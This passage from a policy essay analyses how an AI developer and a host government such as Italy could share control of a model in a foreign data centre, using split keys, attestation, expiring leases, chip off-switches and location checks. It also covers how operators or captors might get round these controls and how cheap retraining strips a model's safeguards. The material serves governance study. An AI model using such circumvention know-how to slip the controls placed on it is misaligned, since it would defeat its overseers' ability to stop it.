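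| Bleu in France | Bleu | Bleu; France by law | Bleu and French authorities | Microsoft writes updates, Bleu installs them | Bleu; Microsoft can end its support |
| Estonian data embassy | Estonia | Estonia; Luxembourg only by breaking the treaty | Estonia | Estonia | Estonia |

None of these arrangements is known to give the host government a formal veto over a particular use of a model that a foreign company runs. Saudi Arabia can decide what Humain does with its own chips because it owns the company that operates them. Elsewhere, the host government can enforce its general laws or cut off the electricity. G42 has members on its joint committee with Microsoft and could object there, but the committee's job is to check that both companies are protecting American technology.

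The UAE could still have an undisclosed right of refusal. Microsoft and G42 have not released their agreement, and Italy's right to consent to a Jupiter launch was also in a document the public could not read. To use such a right, the UAE would need a way to find out in time what Microsoft's customers were doing.

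## Can a two-key rule be enforced on a running AI system?

Two parties can use products on sale today to ensure that an AI system starts only if both agree. Stopping a system that is already running is harder because it requires either chips that nobody sells yet or software that both parties have examined and that the operator cannot change.

In the earlier example of the American model in a data centre outside Milan, the developer and the Italian government might agree that the model should run only while both consent.

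### Splitting a key

The developer first encrypts the weights, which scrambles the file. Anyone can still copy it, but only someone with the key, a string of typically 256 bits, can recover the weights.

The simplest way to require both parties to take part is to split the key with XOR, an operation that compares two bits and gives 0 if they are the same and 1 if they differ. If the key k is 1011, the developer picks a random string of the same length, such as a = 0110, and computes b = k XOR a = 1101. In this 2-of-2 split, one party keeps a and the other keeps b. Combining them with a second XOR recovers the key, since a XOR b = k. Someone who has only b learns nothing about k, because every four-bit key is still equally likely.

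If either party loses its share, nobody can decrypt that copy of the weights. A 1979 scheme by the cryptographer Adi Shamir avoids this by giving shares to three parties, any two of whom can recover the key. It works because two points determine a straight line but one does not.

In a small example of the scheme, the secret is 5 and all arithmetic is modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 17. Whoever sets up the scheme picks a random slope, say 3, which gives the line f(x) = 5 + 3x. The three shares are the line's values at 1, 2 and 3, which are 8, 11 and 14. The secret is the line's value at 0.

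- The holders of 8 and 11 compute 2·8 − 11 = 5.
- The holders of 8 and 14 compute 3·8 − 14 = 10, which is twice the secret.
- The holders of 11 and 14 compute 3·11 − 2·14 = 5.

Someone who has only one share, the 8, can draw a line from it to any of the 17 possible secrets, so that share reveals nothing about the secret. Real systems use a very large prime number instead of 17.

A 2-of-3 split tolerates accidents better than the 2-of-2 rule used for the Jupiter missiles, but it gives no single party a veto. If Italy refuses, the developer and the third holder can start the model anyway.

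Either split also protects the developer much better than it protects Italy, because the developer made the key and could have kept a copy. The developer also has the unencrypted weights in California and could encrypt them again with a key it never shared. Holding half of a secret therefore does not give Italy a veto on its own. The machines in Milan must also be unable to load any model that Italy has not approved, which depends on their software.

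### Checking what the machine runs

Attestation is a cryptographic report by which hardware shows a distant party what software it is running. With attestation, the two parties could start the model like this:

1. Engineers from both sides examine the serving software and agree on a version. They record its fingerprint, a short number that changes if anyone alters a single character.
2. The server in Milan starts in a protected mode. As the software loads, the hardware computes its fingerprint and signs the result with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
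3. The developer and the Italian government each check the signature and compare the fingerprint with the one they agreed on.
4. If it matches, each sends its share of the key, encrypted so that only the protected part of that server can read it.
5. The protected part combines the shares, decrypts the weights and begins answering requests.

Engineers call the protected part a trusted execution environment and the general practice confidential computing. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) explains that the hardware encrypts the memory with keys the machine's operator never has, and that it detects tampering. The operator can then run the model without being able to read or alter it.

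A developer can normally replace a model whenever it likes, so a host's consent goes out of date. If the fingerprint covers the weights and filters as well as the software, any new version will have a new fingerprint, and the Milan machines cannot load it until Italy approves.

The other problem was that Italian officials could not read the allied defence ministry's intercepts. Italy could confirm, without seeing any requests, that the filter it had examined was the one running. It would then no longer have to trust the developer's word that the developer was filtering out targeting requests.

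However, the report covers the software only as it was at launch. If that software later takes instructions from a file that the fingerprint doesn't cover, the attestation will still look perfect. The engineers in step 1 have to catch this, so the quality of their examination matters more than the cryptography.

### After the model has started

A model needs its decryption key only when it starts, and it may then run for months. If Italy withdraws its consent in March, withholding its share of the key has no effect on weights that the machine decrypted in January. The refusal would take effect only at the next restart, which an operator who expected it could delay.

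The usual proposal is an authorisation lease, a permission to run that expires unless the parties renew it. A mechanism in the machine has to enforce the expiry, because an operator who wants to keep running the system can ignore a date in a contract.

Software could enforce the lease. The version that both parties approved could check for a renewal signed by both, and erase the weights from memory if none arrived in time. Attestation would let both parties confirm that this version was running. Existing chips should be able to support this, provided the software has a clock that the operator cannot set back. The lease would be only as secure as the protected environment in which the software runs.

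Building the lease into the chip would be more robust. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes scattering thousands of small circuits across each chip, each doing a simple job the chip depends on, such as routing data. Each circuit generates and sends out a random number. Whoever controls authorisation signs a licence valid only for that number, so licences cannot be reused. The circuit checks the signature and adds to its allowance, which falls by one with every operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the circuit stops working, and so does the chip. Ten thousand of these circuits would take up about 0.5% of the area of an Nvidia H100.

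Petrie also suggests requiring several independent parties to cooperate to issue a licence, mainly to guard against theft of the signing key. The same arrangement would create a two-key rule. It would be better than splitting the decryption key, because the chip could check separate signatures from the developer and Italy without anyone ever assembling a whole key.

The allowance counts operations, not days, so a chip that is mostly idle keeps its permission for longer. It also resets to zero whenever the chip loses power. This could give Italy a quick veto, because it could cut the electricity and then withhold its signature, leaving the developer unable to restart the model when the power came back. That would still stop everything running on those chips, including the hospitals' work.

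Other proposals change what happens when a licence runs out, or which actions need one. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) would let a chip with an expired licence either shut down or keep running at reduced capacity. Reduced capacity would suit a hospital that needs its most urgent work done during a dispute. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) would require licences only for particular actions, such as very large training runs.

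A quicker route is to put the lease in firmware, the low-level software that a manufacturer can update on chips already in use. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, cite an estimate that this could be ready within a year, and note that Intel already activates some features of its Xeon processors remotely. But they rate a firmware lease's resistance to tampering as low. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) raises similar doubts about the firmware protection on chips such as the H100 and concludes that new chips may be necessary.

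### What is on sale

Confidential computing is an ordinary commercial product. According to Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions*, the technology is in its third generation, and the newest system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, protects 72 AI chips and 36 ordinary processors as a single unit. Nvidia says the system is in full production.

The protection used to slow systems down enough to be a good reason not to use it. Asad and Grunseid measured the slowdown on a server with eight of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, running the same work with the protection on and off. The server lost about 1 to 3% of its speed when answering requests. It lost 10 to 13% during training, because the chips have to encrypt the large amounts of data they exchange. Badly configured software lost 30 to 40%, which may explain the technology's reputation for being slow. Asad and Grunseid assumed the protection was secure and did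 not test it.

Several companies now rely on these protections. According to Nvidia, Apple is extending its private AI service to Google's cloud, where devices check that nobody has tampered with the servers before they send any data. Google offers its Gemini models on machines in customers' own buildings, including some with no internet connection, and SC Media lists three Singaporean government agencies among the early users. Cirrascale, which supplies such machines, says the model exists only in memory and that any intrusion makes the machine turn itself off, at which point "the model is gone", as quoted by longform.social. If the company's account of its own product is right, the machine does automatically what Kennedy ordered the custodians of the Jupiters to do by hand.

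A disconnected machine is also where a lease would be most useful, because the developer cannot send the model a command to stop, so the permission has to run out by itself. Petrie notes, as do Al Ramiah and colleagues, that somebody could deliver renewals on a physical storage device.

Nvidia and its partners designed these products mainly to protect models and data from whoever owns the building. In the arrangement Nvidia calls Confidential Bare-Metal, an AI developer operates and checks the machines itself, and the infrastructure owner stays outside the protected boundary. The developer's own software and administrators remain trusted, according to Nvidia's documentation. This arrangement would be very useful to a developer renting space from G42 in Abu Dhabi, but it would not give the government of the United Arab Emirates a veto.

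Adding a two-key rule would not take much new technology. *NVIDIA Releases Zero-Trust AI Factory Reference Architecture* (2026) describes a design, published that March, that withholds the keys to a model until attestation succeeds. The software that releases the keys could also require a second approval. No developer is known to have offered a host government that role.

| Means | State in late 2026 | Whom it mainly protects |
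|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing and attestation | On sale | The developer, and customers with private data |
| Release of keys after attestation | Published design, built from existing parts | The developer |
| Daily integrity checks on chips | Available free, if the chip's owner opts in | The chip's owner |
| Location checks by signal delay | In development at Nvidia | The supplier state |
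| Leases in firmware | Proposed | Whoever signs the renewals |
| Leases in the chip's circuits | Proposed; needs new chips | Whoever signs the renewals |
| Sealed hardware for weights | Research, several years away | The developer |

### Tracking and licensing chips

American politicians have been more interested in where the chips are than in what they run. In principle, checking a chip's location is easy. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip sends back a signed reply, and the server times the round trip. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a server in Milan receives the reply within 4 milliseconds of sending its message, the chip is at most about 400 kilometres away. A slow reply proves little, since the network may just be busy.

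*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) estimates that the firmware would cost less than $1 million to develop and the servers between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. These sums are trivial for Nvidia, which has confirmed that it is working on the idea. The paper rates the method as highly effective, although a determined operator can interfere with the timing, and it does not work while chips are in a warehouse or on a ship. The paper recommends combining the method with inspections.

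Nvidia has so far offered a milder service, Fleet Intelligence, which is free to owners of its data centre chips. Nvidia says the service checks each day that the chips are genuine and that nobody has altered their configuration. These checks work only on the two newest generations of chips. Owners choose whether to install the service, and it cannot change anything on the machine. When Nvidia announced the project in December 2025, the company said its chips contain no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors.

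The Chip Security Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed unanimously in March 2026, would make the Commerce Department require some means of verifying where exported chips are. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the idea "potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman and former chip designer, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that of course they could verify chips' locations, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

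In early December the bill was still being considered for inclusion in the annual defence act. The chairman of the Senate Banking Committee had just endorsed a group of chip measures, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Even if the bill passes, it may not lead to signal-based location checks. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the March text lets the department choose periodic inspections instead and gives it a year to impose any requirement.

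In 2025, US Representative Bill Foster was planning to require that chips not start up without a proper export licence, Reuters reported. The Chip Security Act does not go that far. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* analyses a draft of the Act that bars any feature that could disable a chip without due process and postpones more invasive measures until after a study. For now, Washington seems likely to get better information about chips abroad but no new way to switch them off.

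Location checks would do little for Italy in any case, because Italy already knows where the Milan data centre is. A check on the chips there would not reveal whether the developer had moved the ministry's work to Frankfurt.

### What a second key costs

Requiring two parties makes a system less reliable. If each party is reachable 99% of the time and their failures are independent, a 2-of-2 scheme works 0.99 × 0.99 = 98.01% of the time. That leaves about 174 hours a year when nobody could start the model or renew its lease.

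A 2-of-3 scheme works when at least two of the three parties are reachable. If each is reachable 99% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of this is 0.99³ + 3 × 0.99² × 0.01, or 99.97%, which leaves less than three hours of downtime a year. However, no single party has a veto, because the other two can act without it.

Assuming that the parties fail independently is optimistic, because a cut cable or a war could take two of them offline at once. The hospital also can't tell whether a party is refusing to renew or its server has broken down, unless the party says which.

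A lease reduces the problem, because the parties have to be reachable only when renewal is due. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, to leave time to restore communications. But with a longer lease, a veto also takes longer to take effect. In the earlier example, the ministry sent 10,000 targeting requests a day. The table shows how many the model could still answer after Italy refused to renew, if no filter caught any.

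| Length of lease | Longest wait before a refusal takes effect | Targeting requests in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 hour | About 420 |
| 1 day | 1 day | 10,000 |
| 7 days | 7 days | 70,000 |
| 30 days | 30 days | 300,000 |

The timing of renewals also matters. If the parties renew a 30-day lease every day, the hospital's system can keep running through an outage of about a month, but an Italian refusal also takes about a month to take effect. If they renew only on the last day, a refusal at a random moment takes effect after 15 days on average, but a short outage when renewal is due stops the system.

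A veto that took fifteen minutes to work would have been too slow for a Jupiter. Whether 30 days is too slow for an AI system depends on the use. That delay is probably tolerable in a dispute about how a hospital handles its records, but far too long for targeting in a war, which might be over by then. If the ministry and the hospitals had separate copies of the model on separate machines, Italy could insist on a one-day lease for the ministry and give the hospitals a month.

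### What the keys cannot do

No key shows what a request is for. A lease permits a machine to run, and attestation identifies its software, but neither distinguishes a doctor's request to summarise a phone call from a targeting officer's. The filter has to do that, and it makes errors. Export officials have the same difficulty with chips. Avellar and Grunewald found only two checks on chip use that officials could introduce within about a year, and neither involves looking at the work the chips do. Exporters can compare a customer's declared purpose with its normal line of business, which they rate as low in effectiveness. Auditors can examine how much computing power a cloud provider gives each customer, which they rate as medium, but nobody yet does this for export control.

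These methods also cannot prove that no other copy of the model exists. A protected machine can report that it has erased its weights, but that report does not cover copies stored elsewhere.

Nuclear inspectors had a similar problem with much larger objects. Baker found that the original system for verifying the Non-Proliferation Treaty focused on sites that governments had declared and repeatedly missed secret ones. Its stronger replacement has had no known major failure, partly because national intelligence agencies pass on tips. Those agencies would have a harder time finding a terabyte of data than a uranium plant.

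Even counting machines is harder than it sounds. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server company Super Micro with smuggling chips to China. According to the indictment, which Avellar and Grunewald describe, the men showed inspectors correctly labeled dummy servers.

For a developer, the most serious limit is that the host has the hardware. Confidential computing is good at keeping out a cloud company's staff or another customer on the same machine, but it is not designed to withstand an adversary with physical possession and plenty of time. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that manufacturers gave up some resistance to physical attack to keep the chips fast, so anyone who relies on attestation has to judge the security of the site separately. Published descriptions also disagree on how much protection the chips give. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025)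 says that the Blackwell generation encrypts the chip's own memory, whereas *CloakLM* (2026) says that the hardware only controls access to it.

In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) draw on interviews with more than 20 leaders in industry, government and civil society. They consider confidential computing useful but not designed to withstand sustained attack by the most capable adversaries. To protect against those adversaries, they propose a sealed device that would store the weights and do all the computing inside. They expect it to take several years, and cite estimates of 18 months to 4 years for the tamper-resistance alone. Petrie's chip design has a related weakness. It is mainly meant to stop a well-funded private group from secretly unlocking thousands of chips, and it would be harder to stop a state from doing so openly, as a host government that had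 decided to break its agreement would.

In 1962, Wiesner had the same worry about the coded locks on nuclear weapons. A developer cannot remove the risk but can reduce it by guarding the site or sending only its less valuable models.

### Who makes the lock

The permissive action link would have enforced only the American veto, because Americans designed the lock and held the codes. A lock on an AI system could enforce both countries' vetoes more equally, because a chip can check for an Italian signature as easily as an American one. An official in Rome could withhold the Italian signature without relying on an officer at the site, which on paper is a better veto than Italy had in 1962.

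But Italy would have to trust the chip, which Nvidia designs. Nvidia says it also builds in the keys that sign the attestation reports and runs a service that compares those reports with its own reference values. According to Gekker and colleagues, hardware vendors manage these keys by default in present systems, though sealed devices for model weights might need a different arrangement. The American government could presumably order Nvidia to approve altered firmware or to stop vouching for the machines in Milan, while Italy could do neither. A rule that requires a signature from each government may therefore still favour the United States.

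In the summer of 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over claims that the chips it sold to China could report their location and be shut down remotely (Schneier, 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). Nvidia denies that its chips have these features. A buyer who cannot inspect the design cannot easily check that denial, and an official off-switch would give the buyer more reason to worry.

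Some of these problems can be fixed. Italian engineers could examine the firmware and the serving software line by line, if the companies let them. Petrie recommends taking apart a sample of finished chips to look for unauthorised changes, and proposes permanently building the keys that verify licences into the circuits. If one of those keys were Italy's, no later update could remove the requirement for Italy's signature from chips already delivered. To get its key into the design before manufacture, Italy would have to persuade Nvidia to make a special batch.

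A host that designed its own chips could be confident that its veto worked. But the developer would probably refuse to send its weights to those chips, because it would be trying to protect the weights from the host.

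## Which custody design would serve a host state, and which a developer?

Italy and an American developer could divide control of the Milan data centre in at least five ways:

- Landlord: the developer owns and runs everything, and Italy supplies the land, the electricity and the protection of its police.
- Cut-off: an Italian operator runs the model, but the developer can stop it from California.
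- Two keys: the model runs on a lease that expires unless the developer and the Italian government both renew it.
- Two of three: any two of the developer, the Italian government and a neutral body can renew the lease.
- Own copy: Italy has weights it can read and load onto its own machines, and it needs nobody's permission to run them.

Most host states today provide the land and electricity while foreign firms keep the models and chips, an arrangement that Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend* describes across Latin America, Africa and most of Asia.

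The designs look similar until the parties disagree. The five disputes below show how each design would work in practice. All but the last are based on something that happened to the Jupiters or that officials feared would happen. The comparison assumes that the encryption and the leases work as intended, although a state that held the machines for months might break them.

### Five disputes

The custody designs would have different results if soldiers seized the data centre or a coup installed a new government in Rome. Congressman Holifield feared a seizure at the Jupiter sites, and Turkey had a coup in 1960. If Italy were only a landlord, the developer could erase the weights from the machines' memory, leaving the soldiers with only the chips. A cut-off would be less reliable if it depended on a command from California, because the soldiers could unplug the network cable before the command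 arrived, whereas a lease would expire without one. Under a two-key design, a junta that controlled the ministries in Rome would have Italy's key but would still need the developer's. If any two of three keys were enough, it would need only the neutral body's, and that body would have to decide whether the junta was the Italian government. Washington was dealing with Turkey's junta within days, so a neutral body might well accept one too. If Italy had its own copy, the soldiers would have a working model that nobody could switch off.

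In the second dispute, Washington secretly promises a rival that it will withdraw its best models from Europe, which it has the means to do. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an order of 12 June that barred every foreign national from two of the company's models. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks the Commerce Department probably relied on export control law, which lets it impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter. That quarrel was over a security flaw and did not involve a rival. But the letter gave no details of the government's concern, so a host that lost a model this way might never learn why, just as Fanfani never did.

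A landlord or an Italian operator could do nothing about such an order. A second key would not help, because Italy could use it only to stop the model. Under a two-of-three scheme, Italy and the neutral body could keep renewing the lease, provided the neutral body was beyond the reach of American law and the chips kept accepting the signatures. If Italy had its own copy of the model, it could ignore the order, though it would get no more updates.

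The third dispute is over the allied ministry's targeting. An Italian operator could close the ministry's account the same day. Under two keys, Italy could decline to renew the lease on the ministry's machines. Under two of three, the developer and the neutral body could overrule Italy. As a landlord, Italy would have to go to court or cut the power to stop the ministry. If Italy had its own copy, it would decide every use of that copy. In all five designs, Italy's refusal would cover only machines in Italy.

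Suppose the developer then wants to replace the model that Italy tested with a more capable one, much as Washington replaced the Jupiters with Polaris. If Italy is only the landlord, it has no say. If an Italian operator runs the system, it could decline to install the new version, but only until the developer threatened to cut off the old one. With two keys, Italy could refuse to sign for the new version and the developer could refuse to renew the old one, so the system would stop. The developer can probably bear that for longer than the hospitals can. If two of three keyholders must agree, the neutral body would decide between Italy and the developer. If Italy has its own copy, it could keep using the old version, but that version's faults would remain.

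Finally, the developer might go bankrupt, or a war might cut it off from the model. The Jupiters offer no precedent here, since the United States was not at risk of bankruptcy. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) consider the leading AI companies financially fragile because they have borrowed far ahead of their earnings, though they think a buyer would probably take over a failed one. Until that happened, a landlord's model would stop because no one would be running it, and a model under two keys would stop when the lease expired. A host would want a cut-off that needs a command from the developer, because the model would keep running if no command came. A developer worried about rebel soldiers would want the model to stop unless it sent a renewal.

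| Dispute | Landlord | Cut-off | Two keys | Two of three | Own copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure or coup | Developer | Developer, unless the captors block its command | Developer, once the lease ends | Whichever side the neutral body backs | The captors |
| Supplier state trades the system away | Supplier state | Supplier state | Supplier state | Host, if the neutral body backs it | Host |
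| Host refuses a use | Developer, unless the host shuts the site | Host | Host, once the lease ends | Whichever side the neutral body backs | Host |
| Version the host did not approve | Developer | Developer, by threatening to cut off the old one | Neither; the system stops | Whichever side the neutral body backs | Host |
| Developer fails or is unreachable | Nobody; the service stops | Host, if a cut-off needs a command | Nobody; the system stops | Host, if the neutral body backs it | Host |

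The two-key design is closest to the Jupiter agreements, and under it Italy clearly prevails in only one dispute. A two-of-three design might let Italy keep a system that Washington wanted to withdraw, but Italy would lose its guaranteed veto. Which design Italy should prefer depends on whether it fears losing the system more than losing that veto.

Suppose Italy faces one withdrawal and one unwanted use, and the neutral body backs it 70% of the time. For the hospitals, rate the harm from losing the model at 100 and the harm from an unwanted use at 10. Under two keys, Italy loses the model but blocks the unwanted use, so the total harm is 100. Under two of three, Italy has a 30% chance of losing each dispute, so the expected harm is 0.3 × 100 + 0.3 × 10 = 33. For the ministry's targeting, the ratings are reversed, because Italy cares much more about preventing an unwanted use than about keeping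 the service. The harm is then 10 under two keys and still 33 under two of three. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that Italy should want two of three for the hospitals and two keys for the ministry, which would again require separate machines.

It would also need a neutral body, and none exists. That body would need engineers, an office outside American jurisdiction and the trust of a developer protecting a very valuable secret.

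### What Italy and Turkey could have asked for

Required notice before withdrawal, such as the six months in the Thor agreement, could protect a host state from a hidden deadline like McNamara's. But a developer cannot keep a promise of notice if its own government orders an immediate stop. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access to the two Anthropic models in June with no contractual remedy, because the law had required the withdrawal. They want governments to negotiate assurances with each other: published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exceptions for allies, and remedies. But Kennedy would probably have broken a promise of consultation in October 1962, because giving Turkey notice would have exposed the bargain.

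A lease could be more dependable than a promise. If the developer issued a 90-day lease that it could not revoke, and renewed it every day, Italy would always have about 90 days to find a replacement, whatever Washington ordered. The lease would have to survive a power cut, which the allowance in Petrie's chip design does not. It would barely weaken Italy's own veto over machines that served only the ministry, because Italy could cut their power. The drawback would be mainly for the developer, since anyone who seized the site could also use the machines for up to 90 days.

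Polaris, which replaced the Jupiter, was a better missile, but neither host had a key to it. A host should therefore specify how much control it will have over a replacement, as well as how well the replacement must perform. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend arranging for two suppliers, preferably from different countries, storing a model with published weights at home, and regularly testing the switch from one to another.

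One candidate is Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion weights, and Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 AI chips. British and American government testers had it attack a simulated company network that took 32 steps to break into. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. That difference would matter to a host that relied on AI for cyber defence, but perhaps not to a hospital summarising records.

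A host also needs its own staff inside the facility, as Italy had at the Jupiter sites. Italian engineers running the serving software would protect the host against secrecy, because they would know what the model was doing. They would offer less protection against a cut-off, because they could lose their access overnight. The June order covered foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including Anthropic employees, and the government did not exempt those employees until two weeks later.

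A right to inspect an AI system would have to cover the software, the logs, and tests of the model itself, and someone must be able to carry out the inspections. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that independent testing, including staff, would cost tens of millions of dollars a year. Small hosts could share the work. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that attestation is of little use to a regulator that must verify it alone, but becomes much more useful when several countries agree on a common authority to check it. That seems too pessimistic about a regulator with good engineers, but a common authority would be cheaper and would make it harder for a developer to give each host a different account of the same software.

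Consent to updates is the hardest term to write. Fable 5 came back on 1 July with tighter safeguards. According to Fortune (2026), the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests. Foreign customers could either accept the revised model or go without it. A host might let the developer repair security holes immediately but require its own consent to new weights. The developer would also have to support the old version for, say, a year, because otherwise refusing an update would end in a shutdown. The two sides would still argue about what counts as a repair, because closing a gap in a model's safeguards also changes which requests it refuses.

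### A licensed copy from the supplier

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that the United States, its allies and the leading companies train the most advanced models together in the United States. The project could then send the weights to each member country, where a licensed company or agency would adapt the model and offer it to local users. Belfield compares this to an enrichment plant that sends uranium to power stations. A new international agency could monitor the licensed facilities to stop anyone from copying the weights or retraining the model for dangerous purposes.

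The allies would probably not get a vote. Belfield considers unanimity, majority voting and votes weighted by contribution, but each risks deadlock or the United States being outvoted. He expects Washington to consult its allies and then decide. Their influence would come from being able to leave and take something valuable with them. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan supply most of what it takes to make advanced chips, and Canada, France and Scandinavia have plentiful electricity. Italy and Turkey had nothing comparable to withhold in 1962. Belfield concedes that the threat to leave is weaker than it looks, because the East Asian allies depend on the United States for their defence.

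For a host, a licensed facility would be the cut-off design with inspectors added. Belfield argues that a joint project makes a secret American move against an adversary less likely, because it would be hard to involve the allies without a leak. That is plausible for an attack, which would need the partners' help, but the United States could make a secret concession to a rival without them, as Kennedy did when he kept his concession on the Jupiters from both Italy and Turkey.

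Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a tentative research note, proposes giving the partners more control. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people.) Nine founding countries would each hold part of the encrypted weights, and any six could unlock them. Half the data centres would be in the United States, and the leaders of all nine countries would have access to kill switches, so that Washington could not take over the project.

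The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to settle ordinary questions alone. Releasing or deploying a model would need two-thirds of the votes, so the United States could block it. American negotiators would probably notice that the lock conflicts with this rule, since six other members could unlock the weights despite an American objection that would defeat them in a vote.

### The supplier's objection

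Each facility that holds the weights is another place to steal them from. If each had an independent 1% chance of a successful theft in a year, the chance of at least one theft across ten facilities would be about 9.6%. Belfield acknowledges this risk and cites Klaus Fuchs, who held British citizenship when he passed American atomic secrets to the Soviet Union. He replies that the United States already shares very sensitive intelligence with close allies who meet its security standards. He also notes that in 2024 no AI company's security was likely to stop organised criminals, so keeping the weights at home would not guarantee their safety either.

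A separate worry is misuse, because a host with readable weights can cheaply remove a model's safeguards. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites an experiment in which retraining on ten examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, undid a model's safety training. The researchers used OpenAI's retraining service, so a developer that sells such a service faces the same danger without releasing any weights, but it can at least monitor the service. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to get around the safeguards, which it could not do for a copy on an Italian government machine.

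Gomes argues that refusing access can make matters worse, because people who cannot get a supervised model turn to an unsupervised one. This is a fairly strong argument to governments, since anyone with enough chips can run Kimi K3 or similar models. It is less persuasive to a developer, which would prefer that the unsupervised model be someone else's.

### Doing without the supplier

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry et al., 2025) argues that countries without leading AI companies must either rely on American or Chinese models, which the supplier can cut off, or fall behind. The memo compares four ways out. Buying access leaves a country open to a cut-off. Published models lag behind the best ones by more than six months, and governments may stop companies from releasing the most dangerous. National companies are expensive and duplicate each other's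 work. The memo favors the fourth option, in which middle-sized countries develop a model together and each has guaranteed access to it.

Developing a model jointly with other countries would make a host state a part-owner, and Washington could no longer trade the model away. A partnership of countries with different interests would probably also find it harder than a single state to withhold a model. By 2028, the leading training run is estimated to cost about $6.6 billion and the computers for it about $20.6 billion. Almost none of these countries could afford that alone, but a group could.

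The partnership would still need American chips, as the memo acknowledges. The European Union's five planned AI "gigafactories" would have about 100,000 chips each, so together they would roughly match the 550,000 that Woodward and Rogoyski attribute to a single American site, Colossus 2. Talent may also be scarcer than the memo implies. It counts 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from or working in countries other than the United States and China, but that includes people who moved to America long ago and may not want to leave. The memo argues that clever research can make up for some of the missing computing power, and that the investment would be worthwhile even if the model fell short of the best. Both arguments are reasonable, but the partnership does not exist yet, so it could not help a hospital that loses its model next year.

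Woodward and Rogoyski propose a cheaper option, which is for a country to run a good published or licensed model itself. They distinguish this from depending on a service that a foreign company runs. By that test, Italy would still depend on a service if it were the landlord, held a cut-off or held one of two keys, even though the machines are in Milan. They think almost no country can train a leading model, but that running an existing one at home is affordable, at tens of millions to a few hundred million dollars.

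They consider the objection that June 2026 was an aberration, since access returned within weeks. They answer that governments tend to reuse a power once they have shown that it works, and that Washington has since set up a standing process to review new models before release. They accept a second objection, that export controls on software always leak, but reply that a country locked out for a year or two while the controls fail still suffers. They acknowledge a weakness in their own remedy, which is that Washington was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese published models in July, so a host's fallback could depend on the same government as its main supplier. They advise storing the weights before that happens.

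### What a host can offer

Developers most need computing power, and they need it soon. Leicht argues in *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?* that a company like Anthropic depends so heavily on the giant clusters coming into service this year and next that no country could lure it away without matching them on a similar schedule. A country that wants only a veto has to offer less, but the same reasoning applies. A gigawatt of power that is ready now will give the host more bargaining power than a promise of three gigawatts in 2031. In return, the host could ask for access parity, meaning that any model sold in the United States is also sold in the host country.

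Land and electricity give a host state little leverage when many countries can offer them. In February 2025 France and the United Arab Emirates agreed on a one-gigawatt data centre in France, with joint investment of up to $50 billion. A developer with similar offers elsewhere has little reason to accept difficult terms in Milan.

A host state's customers are harder for a developer to replace than its land. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) treats market size as one source of a country's influence over how companies deploy models there, even if it cannot regulate their creation. Italy used this influence against OpenAI in 2023. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that governments combine their national demand to get better treatment from suppliers. But this influence works on the developer, not on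 the developer's government. In June, Anthropic disabled the models despite its strong commercial interest in keeping its foreign customers.

To influence Washington, a host needs something Washington wants, such as the Dutch machines that make advanced chips. Chatham House advises countries to find one or two such specialities and trade them for guaranteed long-term access to models. Most hosts have no speciality that important, so they would have to bargain through the European Union or a similar group.

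The supplier also sets conditions, such as the limits on working with China that the Emirates accepted. And a host can bargain away its ability to leave without noticing. Leicht argues in *The Future of AI Export Deals* that "sovereign" data centres still need maintenance and a continuing supply of models, and that they become less sovereign as switching developers gets harder. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) recommends portability over self-sufficiency. A host paying for a data centre should at least insist that the chips can run other companies' models.

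### Would a developer accept a host veto?

A developer would prefer the host state to act only as a landlord. It might still accept a dual-key arrangement if the host's veto covered a few named uses on separate machines in the host country. The developer would lose little, since it could serve blocked customers from elsewhere, and it could advertise the veto to other nervous governments. Forethought similarly argues that the United States would be more willing to share control if its partners had a say in only a small number of decisions. A developer would be much less willing to accept a veto over every update, because with twenty hosts it could end up maintaining twenty versions of its model.

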